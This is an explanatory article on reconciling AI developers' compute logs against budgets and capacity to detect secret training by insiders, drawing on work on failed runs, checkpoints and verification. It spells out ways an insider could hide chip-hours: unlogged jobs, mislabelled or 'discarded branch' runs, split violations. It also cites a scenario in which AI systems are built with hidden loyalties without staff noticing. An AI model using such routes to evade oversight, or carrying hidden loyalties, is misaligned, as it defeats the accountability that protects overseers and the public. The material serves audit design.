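# How precisely can an AI developer's compute budget be reconciled? Research slack, failed runs and pooled capacity

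## What does it mean to reconcile an AI developer's compute budget?

An AI developer is a company that trains and runs AI models, and "compute" means both the computing work this takes and the machines that do it. To reconcile a compute budget is to check how much compute people at the company used against how much the company approved and how much its machines could have supplied. Accountants do something similar when they match a firm's ledger against its bank statement and investigate any differences. Some proposals for governing AI companies rely on this kind of check, because large models need so much compute that a secret one should leave a gap in the records. How large the gap must be before anyone could detect it depends on how much compute goes unaccounted for in an ordinary month.

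### Chips, jobs and the log

Most of the work runs on specialised chips called accelerators, the best known of which is the graphics processing unit (GPU). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, defines the layers above the chip. A node is a single computer, which may have several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task, and a data centre is the facility that hosts clusters. A workload is a computational task, such as training a model.

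Researchers on a large cluster usually submit a job, which is a request to run a program on a certain number of chips. Software called the scheduler queues the job until enough chips are free, then assigns them and logs who held which chips, for how long, and how the job ended. The job may finish or crash, its owner may cancel it, or the scheduler may preempt it, which means stopping it to give its chips to a higher-priority job. Slurm, a widely used scheduler from SchedMD, stores these records in a database. According to SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual for its reporting tool, Slurm totals the records by hour, day and month in the background. Ubuntu's copy of the manual lists reports that break down use by user, account, or "wckey", a label that users attach to their jobs.

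The natural unit for such a log is the chip-hour (or GPU-hour), which is one chip held for one hour, whether or not it does anything useful.

Managers decide how many chips each team or project may use. Each gets an approved budget, the chip-hours it is authorised to use in a period, and often a quota, which caps the chips it may hold at one time. Research teams also get exploratory allocations, which are chip-hours for experiments not specified in advance. Many chips are in shared pools, where teams lend out the shares they aren't using. The internal accounting for shared machines can be complicated. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), which divides Google's data-centre emissions among the company's own units, describes how Nest, the smart-home business, pays on paper for services managed by another unit, Compute Engine. Compute Engine in turn bears the cost of the machines and of services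 it uses from elsewhere in the company.

Most of the data needed for a reconciliation already exists. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies log and annotate compute by project, but it found no common standard for doing so. Companies count compute in different ways, and sometimes divisions of the same company do too.

### The worry about insiders

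Whoever controls an AI developer's chips can train a model, alter one, or run many copies of one. A few insiders could do this for purposes their colleagues never approved. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize control of a state. They point out that senior figures in an AI project strongly influence how it allocates compute, and may be able to direct more of it to their own projects. They also argue that if AI systems take over the research, an executive could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without involving any human staff who might notice. The fewer colleagues such a project needs, the more oversight has to rely on tracking the other things it needs, including chips.

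Forethought's remedy includes transparency about "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". For high-stakes uses, including AI research itself, it recommends publishing a redacted version of this information and giving the full version to trusted recipients. These would include a significant number of the company's own employees, executive-branch officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Independent auditors would have enough access to verify the information. Projects that use a lot of compute could also require more signatures and a deeper review than small ones.

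The authors accept the objection that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to abolish the safeguards. They answer that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, and that many people who would seize power if given an easy chance would not work to create that chance. Compute records also have a more mundane weakness, because the people most worth watching are often the ones who approve budgets. An executive with that authority can hide a private project by approving it under a dull title, without tampering with any log.

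### What "compute accounting" means

The definition that fits this problem comes more or less from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how two states that distrust each other could check that both are keeping to an agreement on large AI projects. It uses "compute accounting" to mean estimating the total AI computing a party did, then verifying that the party's declared uses explain a high fraction of that total. If the fraction is high enough, too little is left over for a large secret project, meaning one that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

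*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the procedure in steps. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running parts of the declared workloads on machines that both sides trust. The data centre then argues that there aren't enough unverified chip-hours left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart add that this argument is far from trivial for most ways of classifying what chips are doing.

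In an older sense that is still in use, compute accounting means estimating how much compute one customer consumed on a particular cluster, which is how Heim and colleagues use the term. The simple method multiplies the peak speed of the customer's chips by the time the customer had them and by an assumed level of use. A more direct method reads counters on the chips. Both methods produce a single figure, which is an upper limit on any one workload the customer could have run. That figure is useful to a regulator with a reporting threshold. It also suits export controls, for which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply to their customers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) uses the term differently, to mean adding up the money and compute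 that went into developing a model to determine whether a legal threshold applies to it.

Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that they depart from the older usage (Heim co-wrote both papers). They want to check whether "sources of compute" match "uses of compute". This comparison turns measurement into reconciliation, which requires two figures rather than a single estimate of what a customer used.

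The term "compute budget" is also ambiguous. Heim and colleagues use it for the capacity available to a customer, measured as hardware multiplied by time, whether or not anyone has approved its use. An approved budget is a decision by managers, and people can exceed it, ignore it or write it so loosely that it forbids nothing.

Moving the method from the cloud into a company also changes who keeps the records. Heim and colleagues judge billing records highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, and it helps that the cloud provider keeps them. A developer that owns its chips keeps its own log, and the log's administrator may be one of the insiders. If the developer rents chips, the provider's invoices give an outside count of the available hours that nobody at the developer can edit.

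### Why count chip-hours

Compute can also be counted in operations, the individual multiplications and additions that chips perform, as laws that set thresholds for large models tend to do. Operations are a poor unit for reconciling accounts because, as Baker and colleagues explain, there is no simple way to work out how fast an AI chip is computing, even with instruments attached. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the engineers have done their job. Two records that each show one chip-hour can therefore differ in operations by a factor of ninety.

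Recomputation further complicates reconciliation. During training, a chip often recalculates an intermediate result because fetching the stored copy from memory would be slower. A count of the operations the model needs ("model operations") includes that calculation once, while a count of the operations the hardware performs includes every repetition. An honest company could report either number for the same job.

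Suppose an auditor works from declared operations anyway. Baker and colleagues give the conversion:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a training job used 100,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. An auditor who applies the formula assuming 50%, a commonly achieved level for training, will attribute only 80,000 chip-hours to the job, leaving 20,000 chip-hours of honest work unexplained. An auditor who assumes 30% will attribute about 133,000, which would let the company hide 33,000 chip-hours of other work. Baker and colleagues prefer to err towards the high assumption, since a cheat can't exploit it, and suggest helping honest parties reach the assumed efficiency. That may be reasonable between states, but inside a company, where many jobs are inefficient experiments, it would regularly produce false alarms.

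Chip-hours avoid this problem because the log only needs to show who held a chip and when. They are also the industry's standard billing unit, so there are many ways to count them. But they are a coarse measure. An hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one, so a company with a mixed fleet has to keep a separate count for each type. Chip-hours also don't measure how hard a chip was working.

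Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34% utilisation. That is about 130 million chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost fifteen years.

### Two comparisons on one cluster

The capacity comparison checks the chip-hours that the hardware could have supplied against everything that could have happened to them:

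chips × hours = recorded jobs + idle time + repairs + residual

The residual is whatever the other three terms leave unexplained, so the identity always holds arithmetically. An auditor cares about the size of the residual.

The budget comparison is a subtraction, for each team and for the company as a whole: chip-hours used, minus chip-hours approved.

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 chips, which can supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Managers have approved 600,000 chip-hours, with 350,000 for training a model, 150,000 for exploratory research and 100,000 for testing models. The training team uses exactly its 350,000, the exploratory researchers use 125,000 and the testers use 95,000. Recorded jobs therefore total 570,000, which is 30,000 under budget. Instruments on the machines show 121,000 idle chip-hours, and technicians have logged 22,000 for repairs. That leaves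 a residual of 7,000, about 1% of capacity, from things like unrecorded reboots and clocks that disagree.

The table shows that month and three variations on it.

| Month | Recorded jobs | Idle | Repairs | Residual | Used minus approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 570,000 | 121,000 | 22,000 | 7,000 | −30,000 |
| Training crashes, team repeats 60,000 chip-hours | 630,000 | 61,000 | 22,000 | 7,000 | +30,000 |
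| Insider runs 30,000 outside the log | 570,000 | 91,000 | 22,000 | 37,000 | −30,000 |
| Insider logs 30,000 as exploratory research | 600,000 | 91,000 | 22,000 | 7,000 | 0 |

In the crash, the training team loses 60,000 chip-hours of work and has to repeat it. The team ends the month 17% over its budget, and the company as a whole goes from under budget to over, which finance will want explained. The residual is still 7,000 chip-hours, though, because the scheduler logged the chips used for both the lost work and the repeat, and the extra chip-hours came out of idle time.

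This is why it helps to keep the comparisons separate. Failures, cancellations and changes of plan make the budget comparison noisy but have very little effect on the capacity comparison, as long as the scheduler keeps logging. The unpredictability of research therefore prevents a developer's compute from being reconciled with its budget, but mostly doesn't prevent it from being reconciled with its capacity.

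### Unrecorded and misdescribed workloads

The last two rows of the table include the same secret project, which used 30,000 chip-hours, equal to about 42 chips running all month. In one month it is an unrecorded workload, meaning it used chips but appears in no job record, perhaps because an administrator started it directly on the machines or deleted the entries afterwards. The residual rises from 7,000 to 37,000 chip-hours. The budget comparison doesn't change, because it relies on the job records, which omit the project.

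In the other month, the project is a misdescribed workload. The insider submitted it through the scheduler like any other job, labelled it as tests of data quality, and charged it to the exploratory allocation. The residual stays at 7,000 chip-hours. Exploratory research comes out at 155,000 against an approved 150,000, a 3% overrun that is too small to worry a manager, and the company's total exactly matches the approved figure. This month's budget looks the best of the four, even though it includes the secret project. If the insider had used only 25,000 chip-hours, there would have been no overrun in any category.

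Both are undeclared workloads, but they need different remedies. Baker and colleagues' framework likewise separates checking that declared uses are what the declarer claims from checking that known clusters have no undeclared uses. It also includes the task of finding hidden clusters. The corporate version of a hidden cluster would be chips that never enter the left-hand side of the identity, for example because someone rented them through another account. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheat could combine small violations of different types. An insider might run half a project outside the log and half under a false label, with each half too small to attract attention. They suggest leaving a buffer, for instance by halving the threshold for each check.

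The jump in the residual depends on somebody having measured idle time on the machines themselves. A scheduler counts chips as idle only when it has assigned them to nobody. Slurm's utilisation report divides total time among allocated, down, planned down, idle and planned, according to Ubuntu's copy of the manual. It has no column for unexplained time. ("Planned" time is when nodes were free but the jobs in the queue could not start because of their length or size, according to ManKier's *sreport*, another copy of the manual.) In *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, a thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, someone posted one day's report from May 2021 for a cluster called Niflheim. It lists 98.22% of processor time as allocated, 0.11% as down, 1.67% as reserved and none as idle, which adds up to exactly 100%.

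Those accounts are tidy but close to worthless for detecting unscheduled work, because a program run outside the scheduler would change none of the categories. In the invented example, an auditor who took idle time from the scheduler would still read 121,000 idle and a residual of 7,000, the same as in the quiet month. The utilisation report also does not track one type of reservation, in which jobs already running may continue, according to the ManKier copy. A capacity comparison therefore needs some evidence of activity from outside the scheduler, such as counters on the chips or power meters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied the use of power meters in simulation.

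With that evidence, the question is how large an unrecorded workload could be. Baker and colleagues concede that small uses could go undetected within their sensors' margins of error. Whether an extra 30,000 chip-hours deserves an investigation depends on materiality, the auditors' term for the size above which an error would matter to those who rely on the accounts. Better instruments and tighter logging reduce the residual, and therefore the size of project that could be hidden in it.

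They are much less effective against false labels. To catch one, someone has to compare what a job did with what its owner was supposed to be doing, which is hardest when the approved purpose was vague. Research companies approve a good deal of work with vague purposes because nobody yet knows what the experiments will be.

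## How much of the compute is spent on work that cannot be specified in advance?

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. Only part of that work is open-ended, and large developers rarely disclose how they divide it. The best evidence comes from stock-market filings and from a few open projects that published their compute use in detail.

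### The final run's share

The final training run produces the model a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of such runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Final runs accounted for about 9.6% of OpenAI's total of around $5 billion in 2024. The other two companies were much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

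The totals for the Chinese companies come from documents they published when they went public in January 2026. OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch estimate. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs by converting each run's operations into chip-hours, much as Baker and colleagues do, and multiplying by a price per chip-hour. They didn't know the utilisation or price, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, such as $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They also matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's compute months before they release it.

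These estimates are rough. The cost of a single MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, is put at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo family, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The gap between MiniMax and the other two companies could easily be estimation error, but the finding that final runs take a minority of spending is much more reliable.

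Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. This caveat hardly matters for accounts kept in chip-hours.

According to Epoch AI, R&D compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's and 59% of Z.ai's. The Anthropic figure relies on press reports, and Epoch calls it somewhat speculative.

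### Projects that published their trial runs

Open projects give a better view, because their developers counted the chip-hours directly. An early example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its final run took 31% of the project's compute on the cluster that hosted it.

The Allen Institute for AI has published two papers on its OLMo models. The first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), reports 813 development runs, which used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. It estimates the environmental impact of development at about half that of training. The second paper misquotes this as half of total compute, and so understates how fast development has grown.

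That sequel, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), reports that building Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82.2% went to development. The share varies by stage. Development took 68.5% in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In the next stage, where the team adjusted the mixture of training data, development took 97.5%, or nearly 2.5 million GPU-hours, while the final runs took 62,000. Its share was above 91% in every later stage. The paper attributes the growth in development's share to the number of stages, since each has its own settings to choose and so needs its own experiments. Another 4.9 million GPU-hours of synthetic data generation are counted separately because that work ran on a different type of chip.

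The most detailed account covers Moshi, a speech model that the open-science lab Kyutai built from scratch in nine months. Kyutai gave its training logs to López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, who sorted about 3 million GPU-hours by purpose. Final training took less than 4%. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and a mixture of safety analyses and ablations 11%. (An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to find out whether it was doing anything.)

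| Company or project | Measured in | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, first account | GPU-hours | 59% |
| BLOOM | compute on one cluster | 31% |
| MiniMax | dollars | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Z.ai | dollars | 12.3% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | dollars | 9.6% |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | under 4% |

Some of this spread comes from what each team chose to count, and some from how new the work was. Moshi shows the effect of novelty within one project. Its text model, a fairly standard component, took about 6.5 times the compute of its final run. The main speech model, which had few precedents, took about 40 times the compute of its final run.

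### How much of the remainder is open-ended

According to Denain and Wu, the remainder includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. A team can specify some of this work in advance, so not all of the remainder is slack. If it wants ten million synthetic examples, it can say so and estimate the chip-hours beforehand. It can do the same for a fixed set of safety tests on a finished model. Tuning can only be partly specified, because the team can list the settings it means to try but may not stick to the list.

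López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish research, which they describe as free-range experimentation, from development, a more structured search in preparation for a final run. In their breakdown by training phase, early experimentation accounts for 25% of Moshi's compute. That is probably the best published figure for open-ended work, but it's a low estimate because some of the later design work must have been open-ended too. The 71% for all design and tuning is closer to an upper bound. A company refining a familiar training recipe would presumably have lower percentages than Moshi's.

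Even at the low figure of a quarter, exploratory work would take $1.25 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion, which buys roughly 400 to 800 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. That would be enough for three to six training runs at the 10²⁶-operation threshold, which need about 130 million chip-hours each. If the true share were a tenth, it would still be enough for one. This estimate applies a speech lab's proportions to a company hundreds of times its size, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

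Excluding the text model, Kyutai logged 3,534 runs for Moshi, and 13% of them used 89% of the compute. An auditor could have covered that 89% by reviewing about 460 runs over nine months, fewer than two a day. The roughly 3,000 smaller runs, whose number makes research look unmanageable, used only 11%.

### Why the plan doesn't survive the experiments

Large experiments are easier to review afterward than to plan. Researchers usually try an idea on small models first. They run a sweep (a batch of runs with different settings), then test the best settings on successively larger models to see whether the benefit lasts. Each result determines whether the next experiment is worth running. A manager who approves the full list in advance will include some experiments that the team should cancel and omit others that it will need.

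A hypothetical team has 100,000 approved chip-hours to test a new training method. It plans a sweep of 40 small runs at 500 chip-hours each, then three larger tests, then some repeats and ablations.

| Experiment | Plan | Method fails | Result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Small test | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Medium test | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Large test | 40,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
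| Repeats and ablations | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

If the benefit disappears in the medium test, the team confirms the failure with its repeats, skips the large test and ends at 60,000. If the large test shows half the expected benefit, the team can't tell whether the method has stopped working or the settings are wrong for a model of that size, so it repeats the test with new settings and ends at 140,000. Nobody has wasted anything or lied in either case. The totals differ only because the team may run the large test zero, one or two times.

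A company's total compute use should vary less, relative to its budget, than any one team's. If the three endings are equally likely, the standard deviation for one team is about 33,000 chip-hours, a third of its budget. For 25 such teams with unrelated results, it is about 163,000 chip-hours, or 6.5% of their combined 2.5 million. Real teams are less independent, since a discovery in one can change every team's plans.

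The total can also stay steady because other teams use whatever compute one team gives up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. In August 2026, the company imposed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. The total barely changed, even though a large part of the work was different that week. An on-budget month is therefore weak evidence that researchers did what they had planned.

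### Agents that run experiments

Researchers now delegate much of this work to AI agents, which can write code, launch a training run, watch it and report the results. The agents also need chips. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article about OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the top researchers at up to $23,000 a day. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that usage valued at list prices has recently been growing very fast.

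List prices are what customers pay, so they overstate what the company spends on chips. If the full $7,000 a day went on chips at $2 an hour, it would buy 3,500 chip-hours a day, or 70,000 in a month of 20 working days. The true number is probably well below that, but this upper limit for one heavy user is more than double the 30,000 chip-hours of the hypothetical insider's secret project.

Compute used by agents is hard to reconcile because the chips that run them typically serve many people at once. The scheduler may show one long job where hundreds of researchers made requests. To divide that job among them, the company needs a second log, organised by user. OpenAI clearly has one, since it can rank its researchers by usage, but it admits that its figures cover only most usage, because the tools change so quickly.

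Agents use compute to run, and the experiments they launch use more. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though it notes that its supply of compute had also grown. When a person approves a goal and an agent picks the runs, the approval contains even less information about what the chips will do. People are still involved, though. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Agents may even improve the records, since a company can make them label every job they launch, which human researchers tend to skip.

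### Which model do the hours belong to?

Even with complete records, somebody has to decide which model an experiment was for. López-Rauhut and colleagues could identify which work belonged to Moshi partly because Kyutai was new. They argue that this is harder at an established lab, where projects build on earlier and related work.

Two proposed rules differ on whether to count discarded work. Casper and colleagues would count everything upstream of the final system, including discarded branches, though they accept that basic research is a grey area. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It would also leave out recomputation, because that doesn't make the model more capable.

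The exclusion makes some sense because the Forum wants a number that tracks how capable a model is. But the developer learned what to build from the discarded branches. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who knew what worked could replicate the results for a fraction of the cost, which suggests that much of the value lies in the experiments. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* makes the related point that existing metrics miss some uses of compute that matter for performance.

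Neither rule produces a ledger that an auditor could reconcile. If Olmo 3's developers had followed the Forum's rule, at most 1.5 million of their 8.34 million GPU-hours would have counted towards any model, and the other 6.85 million would have been left out of the reported figures. An insider could hide a private model in those unreported hours by calling it a discarded branch. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. That is sensible for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, but 5% of a 130-million-chip-hour run is 6.5 million chip-hours, as much as the hypothetical 1,000-chip cluster produces in nine months.

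Casper and colleagues' rule would include the missing hours but count some of them twice. The larger Olmo 3 model has two versions, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, which share a base that took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Including everything upstream, the reasoning version took at least 1.22 million GPU-hours and the instruction-following version at least 1.13 million. These add up to 2.35 million, although the final runs for both versions used only 1.22 million. Counting the base twice is right for deciding whether each model crosses a threshold, but it makes the sum useless for checking against the developer's chips.

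Casper and colleagues have their own exclusion, for activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society. The wish to avoid penalising safety work is understandable, but the exclusion gives an insider another label to use for removing hours from the count. Their call for itemised reports is more useful here. A company could enter each chip-hour once, against the job that used it, and note separately which models the job contributed to. It could then apply either rule when it reports to a regulator, without removing anything from the ledger. Basic research and failed runs would stay in the ledger with no model attached.

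## What do failed, cancelled and restarted jobs do to the record?

Failed and abandoned runs take up much of an AI developer's chip time. A job's final status in the scheduler's log is poor evidence for an auditor trying to tell ordinary waste from suspicious use, mostly because people cancel so many runs that are working properly.

### How jobs end

Three organisations have published job outcomes for clusters used to develop models. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes how jobs ended on the Japanese cluster of the same name, which has 800 chips and served a single project that adapted existing language models for medical use. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 chips between them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research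 Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses the largest set, 4 million jobs run over 11 months on two research clusters at Meta. The Meta rows below are for the larger of these clusters, which has about 16,000 chips.

| Cluster | Outcome | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE | Cancelled | – | 73.5% |
| SAKURAONE | Failed | 16.9% | 0.3% |
| Shanghai | Completed | about 53% | 20–30% |
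| Shanghai | Cancelled | about 7% | over 60% |
| Shanghai | Failed | about 40% | about 10% |
| Meta | Completed | 60% | – |
| Meta | Failed | 24% | – |
| Meta | Preempted | 10% | – |
| Meta | Hit by a hardware failure | 0.2% | 18.7% |

Counting failures by job gives nearly the opposite picture from counting them by chip time. In Shanghai, jobs often failed, but failed jobs used a small part of the resources because most mistakes stop a program almost at once. The laboratory's engineers counted 620 type errors, a routine programming slip, and half of those jobs stopped within about 18 seconds. They also counted 54 failures of NVLink, the connection between chips in a server. Those jobs had, on average, held 800 chips and run for more than 14 hours. Infrastructure faults accounted for only 11% of diagnosed failures but 82% of the chip time in failed jobs. An auditor who samples jobs at random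 will therefore find mostly minor programming errors among the failures, and few of the infrastructure faults that took up most of the failed jobs' chip time.

The Meta figure of 18.7% covers the full runtime of the jobs that hardware failures hit. Most of the work in those jobs survived, so the share of runtime lost was smaller.

Older records show how much shorter jobs have become. Microsoft's 2017 trace covers 113,000 jobs on 2,490 chips, and a 2020 trace from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, covers 3.36 million jobs on 6,416 chips. The average job in the Microsoft trace lasted 12.8 times as long as the average job in Shanghai, where the median was two minutes. The Shanghai study attributes the change partly to faster hardware and partly to the many small tests involved in developing a language model. An auditor therefore has many more entries to read for the same number of chip-hours.

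### Why people cancel healthy runs

A team that starts a long training run usually can't tell how many steps it will need. Konishi and colleagues explain that people therefore set the maximum number of steps too high on purpose. They watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors, and stop the run when the loss levels off or the run is clearly going to fail. Runs that reached their goal early and runs that were hopeless are therefore both recorded as "cancelled".

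None of this is unique to language models. Earlier research, including the SenseTime study, found that people cancel jobs when a model is good enough sooner than expected or when they can see that they chose bad settings. The Shanghai study observed two more causes. Sometimes the loss suddenly jumps, and the team stops the job to adjust it. Other times an infrastructure fault stalls a job without producing an error message, and its chips sit idle until somebody looks and cancels it. Konishi and colleagues also found that some faults on SAKURAONE ended in manual cancellations, so the 0.3% for failed jobs doesn't include all the chip time that faults affected.

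People also stop runs to improve them. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted about 55,000 incidents over three months, across 778,135 training jobs at the Chinese technology company. In 17.3% of the incidents, nothing had broken and someone had restarted the job to change its code or data. They also describe one model that trained on 1,000 chips for ten days in 28 separate runs. After a manual restart, the engineers might go back several steps and repeat them to check that the new code gave the same results as the old.

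An insider could train a private model under a false label, watch the loss, and stop the run once the model is good enough. The scheduler would log this as a large cancelled job. Cancelled jobs held most of the chip time on SAKURAONE and in Shanghai. Flagging all the large ones would therefore catch most of the company's honest training along with the insider's run, but ignoring them would exempt most of the compute.

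### Checkpoints, restarts and lost work

A large training run usually spreads one model over hundreds or thousands of chips that work in lockstep, so when one chip fails they all stop. To avoid starting over, the job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, the job loads the last checkpoint and repeats whatever it had done since. Saving more often reduces the work to repeat, but in simple designs the chips must pause during each save.

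*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for managing chip clusters, measured the time lost to failures while a 102-billion-parameter model was trained on 504 chips. For most of the training, a checkpoint was saved about every 2.2 hours. Over 55 days, 23 runs ended abnormally, and each lost 0.98 hours of work on average. Reloading the checkpoint and the data took another 33 minutes.

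Restarting a failed job often takes several tries. The cluster's software retried failed jobs automatically, and Lablup found 12 chains of retries, with 73 attempts in total. Only four of the chains got training running again. Each attempt has its own log entry, so one fault can produce half a dozen entries that look like separate short jobs.

Kokolis and colleagues combine these costs in the effective training time ratio, which is the time a job spends making progress divided by the total time from when it could first have started. The full version includes waiting in the queue. For a long job with top priority, which hardly waits, it simplifies to:

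ratio ≈ [1 − N × r × (u + t/2)] ÷ [1 + w/t]

Here N is the number of servers, r is the failure rate per server, u is the time a restart takes, t is the interval between checkpoints, and w is the time it takes to write one. N × r is the rate at which failures hit the whole job. Each failure costs one restart plus, on average, half an interval of repeated work. The denominator accounts for the time spent writing checkpoints. A classic result by Young and Daly gives the interval that wastes the least time:

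best t ≈ √(2w ÷ (N × r))

Meta's larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days (one server running for one day), and its smaller one had 2.34. The table applies the formula to a job on 1,500 servers, or 12,000 chips, that takes five minutes to restart and five minutes to write a checkpoint. The second column is hypothetical because the smaller cluster has only about 1,000 servers.

| | At 6.50 | At 2.34 |
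|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 148 minutes | 410 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 38 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Numerator | 0.836 | 0.910 |
| Denominator | 1.130 | 1.078 |
| Effective training time ratio | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| Chip-hours for 30 days of progress | 11.7 million | 10.2 million |

The same training run needs about 14% more chip-hours at the higher failure rate. This difference involves no wrongdoing, but it comes to 1.4 million chip-hours, 48 times the 30,000 that the hypothetical insider used.

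Design choices affect this ratio even more than reliability does. If the job with the higher failure rate could write a checkpoint in ten seconds, its ratio would rise to about 0.92. A team with slow checkpoints would use about 24% more chip-hours than a team with fast ones, for the same model on the same machines. To judge whether an overrun is reasonable, an auditor needs the checkpoint settings as well as the failure rate, but scheduler logs may omit those settings because scheduling doesn't require them.

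The formula is an approximation, which Kokolis and colleagues found accurate to within about 5% of a simulation for jobs of 8,000 chips. They could not reliably measure restart and checkpoint overhead across the clusters they operate, so they used typical values from conversations with research teams. An auditor will therefore have to estimate this overhead too.

### How much honest loss to expect

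Well-run jobs have done better than the worked example. A three-month ByteDance training job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time making progress, according to Wan and colleagues, whose system saves checkpoints with almost no pause and keeps spare machines ready. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips.

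Losses can still grow quickly with the size of the job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. With the usual method, in which every chip stops, recovery would take up to 10 of those minutes, leaving as little as 8 for training, or 44% of the time. At that rate, the job would lose about 40 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. To reduce the loss, they divide the chips into groups that each train a copy of the model, so that when one group fails the others carry on. They calculate that this raises the share of time spent training to 80%, so a developer could still honestly lose about 14 million chip-hours a month.

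Failure rates from a smaller job don't reliably predict those of a bigger one. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. If the servers hold eight chips each, a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips is 6.4 per thousand servers per day, nearly three times the rate.

These measurements can also help judge a claim of lost work. In the invented company from the first section, a training team with 350,000 approved chip-hours lost 60,000 in a crash and had to repeat them. Its budget equals about 486 chips running all month, close to the 480 that Lablup's job used. At Lablup's rate of one abnormal ending every 56 hours, the team would expect about 13 in the month. Each would take up roughly an hour and a half in lost work and reloading, for a total of about 9,500 chip-hours, or under 3% of the budget. Failed restart attempts would add to this total.

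A loss of 60,000 chip-hours is more than six times as large, and losing that many at once would mean throwing away about five days of training. That can happen honestly, for instance if a bug corrupts the run and nobody notices until the following week, but ordinary hardware failures don't explain it. A manager should ask which checkpoint the team went back to and why.

Storage records would help to check the answer. Lablup found 523 checkpoints by looking for bursts of writing to the storage system, and could recognise restarts by the surge of reading as each job loaded its data. An insider who invents a failure has to explain why these bursts are missing or come at the wrong times. But storage traffic can only confirm that a job stopped and restarted. It can't rule out a secret training run, which would also save checkpoints.

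### Finding the cause

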